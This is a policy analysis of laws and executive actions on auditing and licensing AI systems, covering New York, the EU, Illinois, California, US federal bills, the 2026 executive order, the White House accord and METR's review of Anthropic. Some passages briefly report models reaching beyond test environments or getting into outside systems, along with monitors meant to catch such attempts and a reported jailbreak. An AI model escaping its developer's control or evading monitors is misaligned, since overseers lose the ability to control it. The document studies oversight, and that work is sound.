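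New York could improve its law at little cost. If every employer had to register its hiring tools with the city, including tools it considers exempt, the city could see which ones had no published audit. If auditors had to send their results directly to a public register, employers could no longer hide bad ones. Neither change would require the city to hire anyone to approve software. Employers would rightly object that they were giving evidence to people who might sue them. But if they can withhold that evidence, the published audits will mainly cover tools that were not a problem, and the law will do little to protect applicants from the others.

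### Does publication change behaviour?

Publishing audits in New York could lead applicants to avoid employers with poor results, employers to switch to fairer tools, and vendors to improve their products before an audit. Applicants probably haven't used the audits this way much. Students trained to look for the documents often failed to find them in half an hour, after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the audits they found contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

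Some employers did respond to the law. One told Wright and colleagues that, to comply, it doesn't use automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this helps applicants, because nobody has to publish a bias audit of the recruiters who do the work instead. The employers that paid for an audit and kept it private also changed their behaviour, but not in the way the council wanted.

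The high published ratios might mean that vendors fixed their tools, or that employers kept poor results private. To tell which, researchers would need results for the same tools from before and after the law, including the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or only made it harder to monitor.

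The European audits should eventually give a better answer, because companies don't choose whether to take part and the public can follow a problem from the auditor's recommendation to the company's promise and then to the next year's audit. If platforms fix most of the problems that auditors identify, that will be reasonable evidence that the process works, although it will be hard to separate the effect of publication from fear of a fine. Researchers could try to separate them by comparing problems that the Commission was investigating with problems that only the auditor had raised.

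Two rounds of audits are too few to show much of a trend. Results can also appear to improve if a platform adopts an easier benchmark or, like X, changes auditors. Comparisons would be more reliable if the Commission set common benchmarks and chose the auditors, or at least required a platform to keep each auditor until that auditor had checked whether the platform had followed its recommendations.

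## Laws that license or register AI auditors

An employer in New York can hire any auditor it considers impartial, and a platform under the Digital Services Act can replace an auditor that criticises it. Some American lawmakers want the government to have more say in who may audit AI. Their laws and proposals license or at least register auditors, but do not certify the AI systems themselves.

Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, but nobody approves the auditors. California will register auditors and give some of them a special status, but its two new laws don't require any developer to hire one. A federal draft from June 2026 would license auditors and require the largest developers to use them.

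| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, the largest, every year | No | No | Yes, the largest, twice a year |
| What does an auditor need from government? | Nothing | Registration, from 2029 | Designation, if it wants the status | A licence |
| Who gets the audit report? | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The client | Not specified | A federal center |
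| Is it law? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) describes the law's yearly outside audit as a first for the United States. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

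The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that trains a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that builds a CV-screening tool on another developer's model would not need an audit. Neither would a laboratory that spent billions on training but had little revenue, although its model could be just as dangerous.

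From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The audit duty starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, if that is later. Most of the Act takes effect a year earlier, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the later date gives the field about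 a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need.

The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements on frameworks, safety reports and truthful statements about risk, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards once a model correctly answers 60% of a set of questions about making pathogens. If the model scores 65% and the company releases it without the safeguards, the auditor should report a deviation. If the company had set the limit at 90%, the same release would comply with its framework, even if most biologists thought the limit was reckless.

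Auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can allow them to read documents only on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly entitle them to interview staff or run the model, so a company could argue that "materials" means only documents.

The auditor's report must contain:

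- whether the company has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and, where the auditor has any, recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given the responsible senior staff real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- how the auditor handles conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
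- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security or to comply with other laws, and must explain them as far as it safely can. If the two authorities ask for access, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone in government will read the full report. The company must keep a complete copy for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

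### What the Illinois law leaves to the developer

The developer checks whether an auditor qualifies when choosing whom to hire, and no one else vets the auditor in advance. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including through experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. If the developer hires an auditor that does not meet these requirements, the attorney general could argue afterwards that no proper audit took place.

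A critical report does not oblige the company to change anything. However, a company violates the Act if it breaks its own framework, so a report that describes a serious deviation gives the attorney general most of what is needed to bring a case. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that has only just reached the revenue threshold, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The biggest developers would find it trivial and may worry more about publicity.

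Illinois avoids one of New York's mistakes by making public which companies owe an audit. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a yearly disclosure statement and pays a fee. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which serves the same purpose as the EU's list of very large platforms. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as names, addresses and owners, and the agency does not assess the model.

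### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit".

The enacted text limits the ban to audits that assess the internal controls, processes or systems a developer or user needs to comply with state law. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the ban as applying to any AI audit. If the maker of the CV-screening tool hired a firm to check its safeguards against discrimination that is illegal in California, the firm would have to register. A university group that tested the tool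 out of curiosity probably would not.

To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and submits its contact details, any accreditations it holds, a list of the California laws it audits under, and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also explain its procedures, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about how accurate its methods are. The agency publishes this information and issues a registration number. The law sets no exam or minimum experience, so registration shows that an auditor has filled in the forms and accepted certain rules, but it is not accreditation in the sense explained at the start.

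Some of these rules are fairly strict. An auditor may not audit a client if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It may not audit its own work, which should stop a consultancy from designing a company's safety controls and then approving them. It may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a job with material responsibility for what the audit covers.

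The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients is weaker. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the client afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the client a report. In it, the auditor must set out the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggest remedies where appropriate, and say what it could not examine. That last requirement is valuable because a reader can otherwise mistake a narrow audit for a thorough one. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so usually only the company that paid for the audit will read it.

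Removal from the register starts with a complaint of misconduct, which anyone can file on the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. A violation is grounds for removal and for referral to the attorney general, but the agency must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Qualified accountants can meet the conflict and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that one of them has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy.

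Complaints are a poor way to find lenient auditors. A company that receives a flattering report has no reason to complain, and outsiders will rarely see the report. An employee of the audit firm is the most likely to complain, and AB 1405 forbids firms to silence or punish employees who report violations. As in New York, the agency should also check some reports itself. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, so the agency could check reports against it.

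### California's independent verification organizations

SB 813 creates a status above registration for AI auditors, called an "independent verification organization" (IVO). The Government Operations Agency gives this designation to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measurements and methods for doing so. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the enacted text, below a summary of an earlier draft.

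By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO. The criteria must cover technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company under assessment. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

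Unlike registration, designation involves a judgement about quality. An applicant must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and the agency can ask for any documents it needs to verify the application. When deciding whether to end a designation, the agency must consider, among other things, lapses in cybersecurity, misleading audit reports and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity.

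An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The company can still hire a more lenient IVO the next year.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and sources of funding. The reports do not have to include what the IVO found in the systems it audits.

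SB 813 explicitly does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, sell or use AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. A developer may still want an assessment to reassure customers or insurers, or because it might affect a court case. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit in line with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

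Suppose a rejected applicant sues the maker of a hiring tool. The company could cite the audit as evidence that it took care, but the court could still find the tool discriminatory. The applicant might use the same audit to show that the company knew about a weakness and ignored it. Letting a company use an audit as evidence is a much smaller reward than the lighter liability that Scherer proposed for certified systems. It is also safer for victims, because a lenient auditor cannot take away their claim.

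The provision may be hard to apply because it refers to audits that follow a "standard identified under this chapter", but the agency's main task is now to set criteria for auditors. Courts may have to decide which audits qualify.

### The standards that the legislature dropped

A version of the bill from two months earlier would have done much more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members would have included two business representatives, an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the attorney general, and the head of the state accountancy board.

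The commission would have set two standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have shown whether a system met the requirements of California law. An "advanced safety standard", which IVOs would have specialised in applying, would have identified systems that substantially exceeded those requirements. Developers could have used the advanced standard to prove that they were careful. Because the scheme was voluntary, the two levels did not depend on how dangerous a system was.

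By 30 August, when the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes, the bill no longer included the commission or either level. Under the July version, a buyer could have taken an IVO's approval to mean that a system had passed a public standard stricter than the law. The state now vouches only for the IVO's expertise, and two IVOs may measure different things and set different thresholds for approval.

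The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the July version unless the legislature amended it. It argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for everything from healthcare to transport, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation without the usual safeguards. TechNet, a trade association, warned of a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut a pilot programme. The committee suggested more staff or expert working groups, and the final law includes the working groups.

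### Whether standards have to come first

Business groups made a related objection to AB 1405. In a joint letter that the committee quotes, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations wrote that auditors should be not only independent but also certified, bound by clear professional standards and answerable for misconduct. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacks standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. On this view, a register of auditors is premature because there is no agreed standard for a good audit.

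McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, responded by presenting their bills as a pair, one to set the standards and the other to list the auditors. McNerney argued that independent experts could keep the standards up to date as the technology changed. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bills, said the state needed a baseline for both who can credibly evaluate AI and what they should measure. The committee drew a similar conclusion from the letter. It noted that several earlier California bills had started with mandatory audits that were later removed, and blamed the lack of a framework for auditors more than a lack of interest in auditing.

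The sponsors' answer was good in July, but the objection has more force against the laws California passed than against the bills they were defending. The legislature has since removed the part that would have set the standards. Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so an auditor can use its own method where none exist. Every auditor must also display its registration number in its advertising. The register will carry a statement that the state does not endorse anyone on it, but customers are more likely to see the advertising.

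California had reasons not to wait for auditing standards before creating its register. The EU tied its high-risk rules to standards that arrived late, and then had to postpone the rules. Auditors also learn by auditing, and the people who write standards need examples of what works. The business groups wanted standards before a register, but the Chamber and TechNet also opposed the body that would have written them. Their position is consistent if national and international organisations write the standards instead, but that could take years. AB 1405 lets California's agency fill some of the gap in standards itself by adopting further professional standards for registered auditors, before or after the register opens.

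Virginia's HB 797, passed in 2026, directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate and recommend legislation to license AI auditors under a new or existing state agency. Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended.

The British government also put preparation first. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, plans a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills that auditors need, which could later lead to professional certification. The plan does not require anyone to buy an audit. This avoids registering auditors before anyone knows what to require of them, but it also gives companies no new reason to hire them.

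### Licensed auditors in the federal draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same revenue and computing thresholds as Illinois. Under the draft, a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs.

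To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a detailed plan of its tests and methods. The Center's director would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The director would have to revoke the licence if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, if technical progress made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

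Within a year of the law's enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to hire a licensed IVO. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The IVO examines whether the developer obeys the law and whether its precautions are adequate. It has access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. It reports to the Center, recommends any corrective action and discloses any material limits on what it could see.
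3. Within 30 days of the audit's completion, the developer tells the Center how it will respond and attaches the IVO's signed opinion on whether that will be enough.
4. Within another 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has actually done.

If an IVO concluded that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the Center. This requirement should help keep the findings current between audits.

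The Center and the IVO could both refer cases to the US attorney general. If a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to make the referral within seven days. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and a court order to comply. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and bring cases. A developer would not need approval before releasing a model, so a licensed auditor's bad opinion would not block the release the way a refused certificate would.

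### How safe is safe enough?

Unlike the Illinois auditor, the federal auditor would have to judge whether the precautions were good enough. The draft's test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $500 billion. It passes if the chance of disaster is below 2%. One IVO might estimate the chance at 1%, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion, and pass it. Another might estimate 3%, or $15 billion, and fail it. Both could be honest and competent, because nobody has good data on how often frontier models cause disasters. A developer that could choose between them would prefer the first. The test also lets a large gain for some people offset a risk of death for others, which many voters would reject if asked directly.

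Still, asking about adequacy is better than asking only whether a company kept promises it wrote itself. The Center could make the estimates more comparable through its rules on minimum audit requirements.

The public would learn less than in Illinois, because audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests and the Center would publish only periodic summaries of findings across companies. Licensed IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Few firms would take on the work without some protection, since a single mistake could cost them billions, but this immunity would remove one of the few reasons a private auditor has to fear being too lenient.

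The audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. During those three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The June draft remained a proposal, but its sponsors put the audit provisions in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. In early September, the page listed no further action.

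The bill divides developers by size, and it counts spending as well as revenue. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds:

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

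The figures cover the previous 36 months. Counting spending adds some laboratories that Illinois would miss, since they train very large models but have little to sell.

The yearly audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows the Illinois one, with a few improvements. The act gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents, and a developer that redacts a published report must send the government the complete version. For very large developers, the IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a finished report before officials saw it.

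Developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the government had licensed one with capacity for another client. This protects them from having to hire an IVO when none is available, a real danger given Europe's shortage of notified bodies. It also means slow licensing would delay the assessments indefinitely.

Unlike the June draft, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. An IVO would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and its report could lead to an order. The government still would not approve models in advance.

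The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's summary names the Illinois law as a target. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, it could displace Illinois's audit requirement, the only state requirement of this kind, before the first audit takes place. California's register might survive because it places duties on auditors rather than developers.

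### Competition between verifiers

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, supports the FRONTIER Act because it licenses competing verifiers and lets them improve their methods, instead of writing one testing method into law. Under the Act, the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in a statute. They are right that Congress could not update a list of tests as quickly as the models change.

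Their argument is weaker on how verifiers would compete. Developers choose and pay them, so a verifier can win business by being more skilful, cheaper or easier to please. Revoking licences after failures would do little to correct this, because disasters should be rare even when the checking is poor. If a careless verifier approved a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 94% chance of a clean record after three years. A verifier whose client's model carried a tenth of the risk would have about a 99% chance, so both would usually have clean records. To tell them apart, the licensing authority would have to examine how they work, for example by repeating some of their tests.

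Changing who pays the auditors would address the cause more directly. According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic, whose own models would need these audits, has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. It also suggested that evaluators publish their own reviews and comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. None of the three state laws adopts either proposal. The FRONTIER Act would still have developers hire their own IVOs, but it would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent of the industry.

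## Voluntary audits and informal licensing in Washington

The FRONTIER Act would license AI auditors and let the government halt a dangerous model, but Congress has not passed it. In 2026 the executive branch adopted looser versions of both ideas without a statute. Officials made one company withdraw two models and asked another to delay a full launch. In September, six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would hire outside auditors.

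### The June order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to selected partners. Newsday (2026) reports that the treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting soon afterwards to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. That spring Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to a Just Security article that favours compulsory review.

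Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but changed his mind hours beforehand, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, mentions reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, had raised concerns. Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Earlier drafts had provided for 90 days of early government access to new models, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the final order provides for up to 30.

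*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the framework unless it was also good at hacking.

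The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Another Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without a statute, and that courts would have blocked any attempt. However, the disclaimer applies only to the section that creates the framework, so it does not limit what officials can do under other laws. Companies also cannot sue to enforce it, because the order gives nobody any rights against the government.

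Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried about how much discretion the NSA director would have. He warned that the government could use the policy against companies it was clashing with, and named Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, but according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the whole public lost access. Both accounts can be true, because an online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

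The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The same article says the government had done no formal testing and had no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

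On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted these partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

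Neither episode followed the procedure in the June order, because the agencies had not yet designed it. They had until 1 August to do so.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that together the steps amount to one. The government determines the standards, who gets a model early and when the public may use it. A comparison with an ordinary licensing law shows where the description fits:

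| Feature of a licensing law | Practice in June and July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A statute creates the power | No AI statute; the Commerce Department used export controls |
| Developers can read the criteria | No published criteria |
| Review comes before release | Yes for GPT-5.6, no for Fable 5 |
| Officials permit the release | Yes for GPT-5.6, according to press reports |
| Going ahead without permission has a cost | No announced penalty, but Anthropic had just lost access to its customers |
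| A developer can appeal | No published procedure |

OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, but it had seen a rival lose two products two weeks earlier, and refusing would have been very risky. "Licensing" is therefore a fair word for what happened. It's harder to say whether officials treat frontier models this way in general, because there are only two known episodes and outsiders cannot see whether other companies have received similar requests.

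The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of any check on the decision. The administration was already fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", so the company's customers had reason to wonder about the motive. Even if officials acted purely on security grounds, nobody outside the government could confirm it.

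The think tank also describes how a president could misuse the choice of trusted partners. For example, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election, deny it to the Democrats, and keep both decisions secret. The think tank wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

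Transformer objects to the timing as well. Withdrawing a model after launch is more disruptive than refusing it a certificate beforehand, because businesses have started to rely on it. A government still needs the power to withdraw models, since some dangers appear only in use, but it should have to use that power less often if there is a proper test before launch.

### The unpublished rules

In July, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the government had not released the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump to ask for its release. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that officials might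 have to withhold some parts, but not the standards, the requirements or how the process works.

In mid-October, Conner still listed basic questions as open, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

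Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, because it prevents cheating and because a precise description of dangerous hacking skills might help attackers. Those reasons don't justify keeping the timetable or the appeals process secret. China publishes the pass marks for its chatbots, even though its rules include political censorship.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The six were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, was not among the six companies.

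Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord to a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. Each company made four commitments:

1. It will have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other computer systems in unintended ways.
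2. An internal team will check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. Basu (2026) describes the accord in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as industry self-regulation that leaves room for later laws. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

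The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee.

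The deadlines remain voluntary, and none sets a date by which the auditor must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive the first report two years later and still have met every deadline. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they are required to have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

### What the accord leaves open

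Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the audit, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these gaps. Under the accord, a firm could help a company design its safety controls and then audit them. California's new law will forbid registered auditors from doing this in the audits the law covers.

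Desai also wants auditors to state what they left out, so that customers don't take a narrow audit as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai would have them disclose their commercial relationships and submit to outside quality review.

The phrase "operating as intended" leaves the same gap as the Illinois audit, because the company decides what it intends. If a company builds a monitor to catch 70% of its model's attempts to get into outside systems, and the monitor catches 72% in tests, then the monitor is operating as intended even though it misses 28% of the attempts.

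The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not commit companies to publishing anything, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place. From 2028, the Illinois law will require the largest developers to publish a redacted report, unless Congress overrides that law first.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside review that began before the accord illustrates what such an audit could involve. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

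Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with their combined time equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

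METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. One main piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities, on which scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

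Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, which would mean a 40% increase in speed instead of 90%. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

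Readers can see only part of the evidence for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable but hard to separate from the company's commercial interest in keeping its methods secret.

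METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot check which one fits best. If a public authority received the full version, as the FRONTIER Act would require for its audits, it could examine the evidence without passing it to Anthropic's competitors.

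The review also showed why access to private documents is useful. METR read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close that estimate was to two.

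METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

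METR seems to have been fairly independent. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR access again afterward, but it was free to refuse, and an evaluator that wants future access has some reason to avoid conflict with the company, even if it isn't paid.

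A three-day document review could satisfy the accord as well as METR's eleven-week examination would. METR examined one question in depth rather than auditing all of Anthropic's safety controls, and no official had to accept or reject its findings.

### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei wants the law to require such checks and to have the government make a decision afterwards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. After Mythos, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

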